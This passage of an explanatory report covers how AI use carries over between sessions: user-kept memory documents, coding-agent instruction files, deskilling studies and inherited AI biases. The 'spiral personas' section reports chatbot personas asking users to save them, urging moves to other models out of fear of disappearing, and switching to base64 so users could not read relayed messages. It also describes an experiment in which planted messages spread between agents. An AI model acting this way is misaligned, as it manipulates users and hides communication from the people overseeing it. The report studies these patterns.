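She would see New York's opening notice, but she probably already knows that the companion is not a person, as the users who mourned Soulmate did. Repetition may also weaken a notice. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after clicking through dozens of harmless ones. That was a programming task, so it is only indirect evidence about companion apps. A direct test would randomly assign users to receive reminders or none, then check months later whether the reminded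 group used the app less, spent more time with other people or coped better with its closure.

China's proposed dependence warnings address the problem more directly, because they are triggered by the user's state rather than by elapsed time. But dependence shows mainly in a pattern across sessions, such as more frequent visits or failed attempts to stop, and a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions can't detect that pattern unless the user describes it. The company could still detect part of it from a log of when each account was active, without giving the chatbot any memory of what the user said.

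## Text that users carry from one conversation to the next

Owen's trust in his assistant affects how closely he reads its letters, but neither that trust nor his habit of opening the assistant before he checks the repairs policy ever enters the context window. When he pastes in the saved text of Monday's request on Thursday, however, the model receives text from an earlier session and can build on it.

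People save several kinds of text, and a model can recover more from some than from others.

| Text | Who usually writes it | What a model can recover | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted transcript | User and assistant | Almost everything either of them typed | What the user did afterwards, and anything that doesn't fit in the context window |
| Custom instructions | The user, sometimes with the assistant's help | Preferences and rules | The occasions that led to them |
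| Description of a persona | The user, the assistant or both | A name, a history, a way of speaking | Whatever the old model's weights added to the character |
| Project notes | Either | Facts and decisions | Doubts and rejected options, unless someone noted them |
| Instruction file kept with code | Developers and their coding tools | Commands and rules | Usually the reason for each rule |

### How one session can leave a message for the next

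Suppose Owen ends a long session by asking for a summary that he can use next time.

1. The model writes a page about the letters, the tone he prefers and his colleague, who "leaves work to others".
2. Owen copies the page into his notes and closes the window. The system keeps nothing.
3. A week later he starts a new session and pastes the page above his first request. It can now affect every reply in that session.
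4. Before he leaves, he asks for an updated page. The model writes one from the old page and the new conversation, and Owen saves it over the old version.

Owen has now carried information from one session of a memoryless system to the next. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the model only has to produce something Owen thinks is worth keeping. A page like this could even record which stage of a plan a model had reached.

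Saved text doesn't fade as memories do. In the stock model, r is 1 for any sentence Owen pastes back unchanged, and each update can add more. But he can read the page and delete a line he disagrees with, which is harder to do with a habit. If he leaves in the guess about his colleague, it returns every time he pastes in the page.

Some saved text also includes a request to save it or pass it on. Such text is more likely than other text to reappear in later conversations, whether or not anyone planned it.

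### Repairing what a chatbot forgot

Many users restore missing information without keeping files. For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users in July and August 2025, eight of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI. Eleven described being bothered when a chatbot forgot something, but this doesn't show how common the problem is, because Danisan had asked for people who remembered such an incident. Six minded more when the forgotten information was personal, and one compared the experience to a sister forgetting their birthday.

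Several users re-entered the information themselves. One typed reminders such as "don't you remember?", and another started a new chat and restated the situation. A third kept repeating their version of events until the chatbot accepted it, and abandoned the chatbot if that failed. Only one described copying out chat logs and condensing them into bullet points. The others mostly retyped the information from memory.

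Restoring information didn't always work. One participant had been in a minor car crash and wanted a letter defending the driver of car B, but the chatbot kept writing it from the other driver's point of view, even after a reminder. Three participants shared less about themselves after such lapses, so later sessions had less information about them. Two others were as open as before or more so.

Danisan recruited through Reddit and personal contacts, and the sample probably leaves out people who had given up on chatbots. The interviews also don't separate forgetting between sessions from forgetting within a long one. They are good evidence that users can keep a conversation going despite the forgetting, but they don't show how much users usually carry over.

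People in romantic relationships with chatbots can be far more systematic. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws on a survey, Reddit posts and interviews with 13 people whose companions ran on general assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants kept "memory documents" in services such as Google Docs and pruned them when they grew too long or out of date. One had saved the companion's description of itself "in case I need to remind him". Some said the companion had asked for such documents, and others said it had written them.

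After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, several participants moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or other models by copying over the logs and custom instructions. Many said the companion had encouraged the move, sometimes speaking of panic or a fear of disappearing. One participant found that the companion said the same things on Grok as on ChatGPT, though "maybe a little less poetic".

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many users think of their companion as separate from the product, and keep character descriptions, exported chats and personality prompts so they can move it to another platform. Others see the companion and the platform as inseparable, and for them a description pasted into another model would be a poor substitute.

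Users may also have to save a companion in a hurry. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes a Chinese platform that advised users to copy or screenshot their chats before it retired its AI agents. Such backups may be incomplete or insufficient to preserve a companion's identity, according to the paper.

An opinion essay, *When Users Become the Continuity Layer*, calls carrying text between conversations unpaid labour that hides the product's failures. The essay offers no data, and some users also value their memory documents as keepsakes. Users who hold the text themselves can take it to a competitor, which is harder when the only copy is in a company's memory feature.

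### Instruction files at work

Programmers routinely carry text between sessions. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Developers use it for instructions they would otherwise have to repeat, such as how to run the tests. They keep the file with the project's code, so it would survive if the AI company deleted all the data it held. Unlike Owen's notes, it also reaches the model without anyone having to remember to paste it in.

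In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In October 2026, 26% of them had a file of instructions for coding agents, as did 60% of the 89 most popular. A typical project's instructions were about 800 words long.

In at least some projects, the AI agent in one session helps write these instructions for the next. About a third of the projects' instructions contained text from a generator, another tool or a shared source, or began in a change that an AI agent signed. Agents also signed about a quarter of all changes to the files. Those signatures don't show which words an agent wrote, and many tools don't sign their changes, so the share of AI-written text could be higher or lower.

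In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks with and without the files. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and raised costs by over 20%. Their success rate rose by about 2% with developer-provided files and fell slightly with AI-generated ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Carried text can therefore influence later sessions without improving the results, at least with the models of 2025.

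The files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues studied 2,303 of them in *Agent READMEs* (2025) and found that developers mostly make small additions and seldom delete anything. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites research in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Through such a rule, a mistake in one session can affect every later session, including those that run on a different model.

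*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes doing this deliberately. Whenever a reviewer catches a mistake that could recur, the team adds a rule against it. The paper calls this a "ratchet effect", because the set of errors an agent can catch in its own work only grows.

However, rules can outlive their usefulness. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a file that contains an instruction to use a certain command for progress messages. The line may only describe how the code looked when someone wrote it, but it still reads as an order after the code has changed. Claude Code makes this worse by instructing the model that the file overrides its default behaviour. In Zarzycki's census, 74% of instructions came without a reason, so it isn't easy for a new developer or a model to work out which ones still apply.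 The ratchet proposal would help because it stores a reason and a date with each rule.

### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez's September 2025 essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, contains the boldest claims about carried text. Lopez manually reviewed hundreds of Reddit accounts, looking at people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. The chatbot characters wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez calls them spiral personas. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and few until the start of April, when the number jumped, mainly among users of GPT-4o.

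Users saved and posted two kinds of text. *Seeds* are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. *Spores* are fuller records from which a user can restore one particular persona. Most people kept their spores to themselves, but some spread them widely. Users also posted manifestos by the personas, many openly intended for the training data of future models.

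Users fairly commonly moved a persona to another model, and Lopez writes that this often seemed to be the AI's suggestion. Some users also carried messages between two personas by copying and pasting. In one such exchange the personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without a tool, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on and couldn't object to it.

The wave began to subside in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company brought it back within days.

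ChatGPT had begun to draw on past chats on 10 April, and some users partly credited this for their personas. Lopez thinks an update to GPT-4o on 27 March is a likelier cause, because the jump came before the memory feature. The moves to other companies' models are better evidence for the role of text that users carry, since ChatGPT's stored memories aren't available in Claude or Grok unless the user copies them there.

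All of this evidence comes from people who chose to post publicly. Nobody knows how many people were involved, how many tried a seed and lost interest, or how many kept a persona in private. The month-by-month story is a composite, and Lopez says the timing varied a lot between users. Lopez also found few full transcripts, so it is usually impossible to check whether the persona or the user first suggested saving a text or changing models.

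*Large Language Lovers* supports some of the account, since its participants also described companions that asked for memory documents and urged them to switch platforms. But they too were describing their own relationships from memory, and a model playing a devoted partner may say it fears disappearing simply because its user has mentioned an upcoming update.

The word "parasitic" is open to dispute. One commenter on the essay argued that people who believe an AI is a sentient being in trouble would naturally want to help it, which is misguided altruism rather than infection. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christians that never mentions what they believe. Lopez replied that a persona can still harm a user who has good motives, and that many users also acted out of a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged.

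On either view, the text users carry links one conversation to the next. But if they carry it out of sympathy, the link depends on a belief about the AI and should break when they lose that belief. Lopez reports that users most often recovered after catching the AI in a blatant lie, which fits this explanation.

### The text as the thing that spreads

A later refinement of the parasite idea holds that the pattern of text is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Texts that prompt more people to save and share them become more common. On this view, a persona's apparent intentions reveal little about the danger, because a persona that seems to want only friendship may still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively at its users' expense.

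If this view is right, texts should specialise, with some suited to long relationships and others to rapid posting. Features that help a text survive copying, such as pleas for continuity, should last longer than decoration such as spirals. If companies train their models to avoid known versions, subtler ones should appear within months. There should be many mild cases of harm, some severe ones and fewer in between. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. One weakness of the comparison with biology is that people and models can rewrite a text on purpose, so it can change much faster than a parasite evolves.

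In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea using AI agents with no people in between. They planted a message in one agent's files and had that agent talk to a fresh one. They then wiped both context windows, so the message could continue only if the second agent had saved it in its own files. The chain went on for up to ten such steps.

Some messages kept spreading just as well even as they lost their original content. A call for AI rights became an invitation to treat other minds as real, and a claim about American dominance became a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. Messages lasted better when they included orders to copy them word for word. These results support the idea that a text can spread independently of the belief it started with.

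Another result makes the Reddit evidence harder to interpret. Messages on unrelated subjects often picked up the same themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, which the researchers think models may associate with the spread of ideas. Two strangers could get similar texts from their chatbots without either having copied the other. This could explain some of the cases Lopez describes, in which users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts.

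The experiment shows that such spread is possible, not that it is common. The researchers had optimized the messages to spread, harmful ones spread less well, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. The agents also saved their own files, whereas a chatbot user can choose not to save the text.

Follow-up on the Reddit cases has been informal. By December 2025 only about half of the original accounts were still active, and the moderator of a forum that used to get many such posts later estimated that the number of posts had fallen to between a third and a half of its earlier level. People may have lost interest, or the change of models may have made the personas harder to sustain. The seeds and spores could still be copied, but they had no effect unless someone pasted them into a new conversation.

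## Skills and workplaces that come to depend on the tool

If Owen's assistant went down for a day, his letters would take longer and probably be worse. That would show the assistant is useful, but not that using it had changed him. A carpenter works more slowly without a power saw, just as she did before she bought one.

Researchers can distinguish the effect of losing a tool from a change in the person by testing users without the tool and comparing them with people who never had it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a drop in performance when help disappears is not in itself evidence of damage. But if former users do worse than people who never had the tool, its absence can't explain the difference, since neither group has it.

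Even then, the former users may only have missed practice that the others got, rather than lost a skill or knowledge they once had. Owen, for example, never knew the repairs policy, so he can't have forgotten it. To tell loss from missed practice, researchers also have to test people before they start using the tool.

### Unaided work after a short session

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution in advance, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their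 answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

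The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when they removed the AI, so that both groups lost something. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

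How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and may not have shown who was already inclined to take shortcuts.

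Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, making working alone feel harder and delegating more attractive. The effect would then compound, with each session making further delegation more likely. But the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, and that annoyance could have passed within hours.

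A longer experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, shows people missing out on practice rather than losing a skill. Its 124 participants solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help at a low penalty, help at a high penalty or no help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point.

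Nearly everyone improved. At the start, people placed about two objects correctly per minute. That rate rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and none is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large in the predicted direction almost one time in ten. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which would have diluted any effect. In the last phase the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had been offered none.

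The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help modestly predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked did not. Someone who struggles for a minute before asking gets some practice that they would mostly miss by asking at once. People chose how long to try, so more motivated participants may have both tried longer and learned more.

### A fragile loss in school mathematics

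In the most widely cited classroom experiment, Bastani and colleagues had high-school students practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI. One version answered whatever students asked, while the other was a tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Minutes after practising, students took an exam without AI, on problems that matched the ones they had practised.

| Difference from students without AI, on a 100-point scale | While practising | In the exam |
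|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 |

The 5.4-point loss is the source of the often repeated figure that students who used GPT-4 freely did 17% worse without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues obtained the same numbers from the original data, then checked how certain they were. Students in one classroom share a teacher and a timetable, so the 2,848 results come from only 44 independent units, the classrooms, and 13 of those had the ordinary chatbot. In six of the 13, the teacher had no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

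Under methods suited to so few classrooms, the ordinary chatbot's plausible effect ranges from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The estimated loss also shrinks to 2.0 points without adjustment for differences between teachers. The chatbot may well have harmed students' learning, but this experiment can't establish that it did.

The gains during practice remain when the same methods are applied. Students with the tutor did far better than the others while they had it, but no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only their practice work would have greatly overestimated what they could do alone. Owen's manager, who sees only his finished letters, could make the same mistake.

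### Gains that partly carry over

AI help can also leave people better off. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to work out the cause from several documents and write a reply, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, without the assistant, they answered questions about the cause and the documents' contents.

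The assistant raised the quality of the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more. In the follow-up, the less educated group still did 0.17 standard deviations better than similar people who had worked alone. The more educated group's advantage was 0.07, which could be due to chance.

This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' results than it seems to. Their participants faced new problems after the AI was gone. The Argentine follow-up asked about the problem the assistant had just helped to solve, so it tested whether people had taken in the answer. Cruces and colleagues themselves avoid the word "learning" and speak of gains that carry over.

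Many people evidently had not taken in much. Among those who used the assistant, 64% of the final replies included AI text copied and pasted in full. Among people who had asked for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average on it and those who rushed handed in equally good replies, but the slower group scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher in the follow-up. Here, too, people had chosen how much effort to make.

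Some evidence also suggests that using AI can improve later work. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who had practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. An AI draft can serve as an example to learn from, at least for someone who studies it. Owen reads his drafts only once before sending them, so the tenant might learn the repairs policy from them, but Owen probably won't.

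### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Most of these participants were new to the task or had little at stake. Studying doctors who have done a procedure thousands of times is a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months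 before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. But they didn't compare these clinics with any that never adopted the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

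The results with AI switched on also fit this explanation. During the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may help less than earlier trials implied, because those trials compared it with doctors whose unaided skills had already slipped. A simpler possibility is that doctors were more rushed or saw a different mix of patients, which lowered detection throughout the second period, and the software made up some of the difference.

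*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. However, at least two other colonoscopy studies are relevant. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable.

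| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before. The data make a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. But the software had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

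The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. Their rate was higher afterwards mostly because of which doctors did the examinations. The three with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the 476 in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, they detected no change from before AI. But doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve anyway over the roughly 17 months between the first phase and the last. As in Poland, nobody followed a similar group who never had the software, so the study can't rule out that AI held back some of that improvement.

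A 2025 commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 examinations over three years at one centre. Doctors' detection without the software did not decline, and those who were already good at finding growths got better. The research team included developers of the software. Training with AI may help beginners too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with detection software later did better on quality measures when they worked independently, though the study covered only six doctors.

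The Polish result is therefore an early warning that later work has not confirmed. Detection software may also be a mild case, because the doctor still steers the camera and watches the whole screen, whereas Owen's assistant writes the entire letter.

### A model of skill and delegation

All these studies stop within minutes, months or at most a few years. *The enrichment paradox*, whose simulated users end up either skilled or dependent, is an attempt to work out where continued delegation would lead. *The enrichment paradox* describes a person's skill by a number H, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and the share of tasks they hand to AI by D. Skill changes at the rate

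dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at a speed set by α. It needs practice (1 − D), some existing skill to build on (H) and room for improvement (1 − H). The number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which has a speed set by β and grows with delegation.

Suppose D stays fixed, people learn and forget at the same rate, and ε is small enough to ignore. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting, so that H(1 − H)(1 − D) = HD. Dividing both sides by H and by (1 − D) gives

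H = 1 − D/(1 − D)

Someone who delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.75. At two-fifths it is 0.33, and at half it is zero. Skill disappears well before delegation is complete because less practice slows learning while more disuse speeds up forgetting. The result depends heavily on the rates of learning and forgetting. If people learn four times as fast as they forget, delegating half of their tasks leaves them with a skill of 0.75 instead of zero.

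In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and even more when others around them delegate. This creates a feedback loop, since losing skill widens the gap between the person and the AI, which leads to more delegation and less practice.

The researchers simulated 100 people with different levels of AI ability:

| AI ability (K) | Average human skill at the end |
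|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply near K = 0.85, so a small improvement in the AI there can reduce skill far more than a larger improvement at a lower K. Under other assumptions, this threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92. In the equations without randomness, a fully skilled person who delegates nothing stays out of the feedback loop until K reaches 1, but random variation in the simulation pushes people into it earlier.

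The paper estimates K by dividing AI systems' scores on professional tests by those of human experts. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025. If the model were right, a collapse in skills should already be under way. The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis because existing data can be used to study how fast people forget, but not whether their skills collapse suddenly at that point.

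### Is the loss permanent?

The paper claims that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it, because someone with no skill relearns at a rate of only α times ε, a hundredth of α. If learning stayed that slow, full recovery would take about 100/α.

But learning doesn't stay that slow in the equation, because each bit of recovered skill speeds up the next. With the AI gone (D = 0), a person goes from no skill to half of full skill in about 4.6/α, more than 20 times sooner than that. The paper's own tests support this, with recovery taking 78 units of model time when ε is 0.01 and 28 when it is 0.25. A person who has lost a skill entirely can learn it again as a beginner would. A whole society may find relearning harder if it has also lost its teachers and training programmes.

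In the model, delegation traps people. As long as the AI is available and better than they are, they keep handing over tasks and never start to practise. It takes a rule, a decision or an outage to break this pattern.

### How well the model fits

The model's link to real data is weak. The researchers chose a forgetting rate for each of four fields to match a single decline in that field. Some rate will fit any single decline over a known period, so the match isn't evidence for the equations.

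Two of the four declines are the disputed results from school mathematics and Polish colonoscopy. The colonoscopy calculation also assumes the doctors delegated everything for 12 weeks, although they did 47% of the examinations in the second period without AI. For airline pilots, the researchers counted a 38% failure rate on certain simulator tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. The model fits these 102 scores closely with three adjustable numbers. But the researchers used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. At best, the fit shows that scores tended to fall more where internet use was high. Curriculum changes, migration or time spent on phones could also explain that pattern.

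The model also leaves out most of what people do with the time they save. In an extended version with two skills, people who spent all the freed time on the second skill became slightly more capable overall, but only until the AI could do that one too. Whether Owen is worse off depends partly on whether he spends the saved hours visiting tenants or answering more letters.

### Practising without AI

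The obvious remedy is to do some of the work unaided. With K at 0.9, *The enrichment paradox* simulates rules that require people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI:

| Share of tasks without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper describes the 20% rule, or one day a week, as preserving 92% more skill than no rule. That is correct, but very little skill remains without the rule. With it, people would still lose over two-thirds of full skill, and keeping half would take two days a week. Each extra day helps more than the one before, so in this model a token amount of practice preserves less skill per day than a larger amount.

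The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a version of this remedy for airline pilots, who are advised to fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Doctors at the Polish clinics had far more unaided practice than that, since AI was off for almost half of their examinations. If the fall in detection there was real and AI caused it, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software. More such days would not necessarily fix that.

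Practice can also happen within a session. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI tools could delay help, give partial hints or encourage people to make a first attempt. Owen could look up the repairs policy and write down his decision before asking for a draft. An assistant without memory can't tell when he needs the practice, so he or his employer has to make that a rule and keep to it.

None of the experiments varied how much people practiced without AI. A direct test would randomly assign employees to zero, one or two days a week without AI and compare their unaided work after several months. It would also have to include people who never use AI, to show how much skill the practice preserved.

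### When the workplace adapts

An organisation can come to depend on an assistant even if nobody in it loses any skill. Suppose Owen's housing association receives 30 complaints a day. Without the assistant, one person can answer six, so the association needs five people. With it, each person can answer ten. Over a year, two people leave and the association doesn't replace them. If the assistant then became unavailable, the remaining three could answer only 18 complaints a day.

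If the assistant then goes down, the remaining three can answer 18 letters a day, and 12 go unanswered. After a week the backlog is 60. It doesn't shrink when the service returns, because three people with the assistant can only just keep up with new complaints. They have to work overtime or let tenants wait. If they had also become a fifth slower at writing letters alone, the daily shortfall would be about 16 instead of 12, so most of it would still come from the two missing colleagues.

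The association may also make less visible changes, such as promising tenants a reply within two days instead of five, no longer training new staff in the repairs policy, or letting its old template letters go out of date. Each change is sensible while the assistant works, but together they make it hard for the association to stop using it. The association then depends on the assistant, even though any one employee could give it up without distress.

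Rotas, budgets and promises to tenants carry this dependence from one session to the next without the assistant having to remember any of them. The dependence can also outlast the people who created it. Someone who joins after Owen leaves will inherit the two-day deadline without having chosen to rely on AI, and may find that no colleague knows the policy well enough to teach it.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is the best-known case of an AI tool being suddenly withdrawn. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which used GitHub activity to show that the ban affected more and less experienced programmers differently. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and few employers could have cut staff or changed deadlines because of it. A ban of the same length today could be much more disruptive. Such a study also can't separate the effect of losing the tool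 from the ways that using it had changed the programmers, without a measure of how they would have worked if they had never used it.

Employers can find out more cheaply how much they depend on the tool by switching it off on purpose. *The enrichment paradox* compares this to a fire drill. If Owen's association went without the assistant every Friday, it would answer 138 letters a week instead of 150, a loss of 8%. Covering that would take about a quarter of one more post. In return, the staff would get regular practice, and the association would learn each week how many letters it could answer without the assistant. If that number fell over the year with the same staff and the same kinds of complaint, it would suggest that the staff, and not only the rota, had come to depend on the assistant.

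## Beliefs and judgements that outlast the conversation

Owen came to believe his assistant's guess that a colleague was leaving her work to him. He kept that belief after the conversation, though he hadn't lost a skill or formed a habit.

A user may keep a belief about one thing, like this one, or a way of judging that he applies to new cases. A way of judging can do more harm or more good. If Owen had picked up a wrong idea of which repairs are urgent, it would have affected how he judged every complaint he read afterwards, including the ones he handled alone.

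### A mistake that medical students took with them

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells, and a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. (For some students the colours had the opposite meaning.) The students first judged 60 pictures, and half of the students also saw recommendations from a supposed AI. These were correct for 50 pictures and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Nobody was told which answers were correct. All the students then judged 25 new pictures without advice.

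| Pictures | Answers counted | Had AI advice | Never had AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, first phase | Wrong | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, second phase | Wrong | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly split, second phase | Same category as the AI's error | 76% | 39% |
| All others, second phase | Wrong | About 0% | 2% |

After the advice stopped, the error rate stayed at about three-quarters of its earlier level. The error also appeared with evenly split pictures, which have no right answer and which the AI had never judged.

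Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one wrong rule could explain all of these results. A student who has learned to call a sample positive once about 40% of its cells are dark will misjudge pictures at that level and call evenly split ones positive. The student will also find pictures with 60% dark cells easier, because they are now further from the borderline. One rule learned from an AI can therefore improve some judgements and worsen others.

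Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also object to the significance tests, which treat every answer as independent although each student gave several. The 26% error rate comes from 215 answers by 43 students, so about a dozen students who got all five pictures wrong could account for it. Even then, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference, because the comparison group made only two or three such errors in total. The objection is more serious for the finding that AI advice slightly improved the other answers, because that finding rests on roughly a dozen errors in the comparison group, and a few careless students could have made them all.

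Vicente and Matute had earlier found the same effect in the general public, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of that experiment was "not consistent with medical imaging". The task was much easier than reading a real scan, as the comparison group's 1% error rate shows, but it is still striking that so many students copied an error they could have caught by looking. The students who made this error most often when working alone also tended to rate the AI as more accurate.

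What people keep may depend on how the AI gives its advice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a later experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which some medical students found out after each case whether they and the AI had been right. When these students later worked alone, they got 56% of cases right where the answer depended on a rule nobody had told them, compared with 48% for students who had seen only the AI's advice and 46% for those who had also seen how confident it was. But the correct answer in all these cases was "positive", so the feedback may only have made students more likely to give that answer. The students who got feedback did slightly worse on the other cases, and all three groups had about the same overall score.

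In the first experiment, the unaided phase came straight after the advice, so it does not show whether the students would still have made the AI's mistake the following week. Vicente and colleagues call for a test after a break.

### How a small bias grows

The students' AI made the same large error from the start. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied how a bias too small to notice can grow as it passes from people to an AI and back. The main experiment had four steps.

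1. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on those 5,000 answers. When it judged new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
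3. Fifty new people practised the task alone until they showed no bias. Then, for each of 300 more groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own.
4. These people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, drifted. They answered "more sad" 51% of the time in the first 50 groups and 61% in the last 50.

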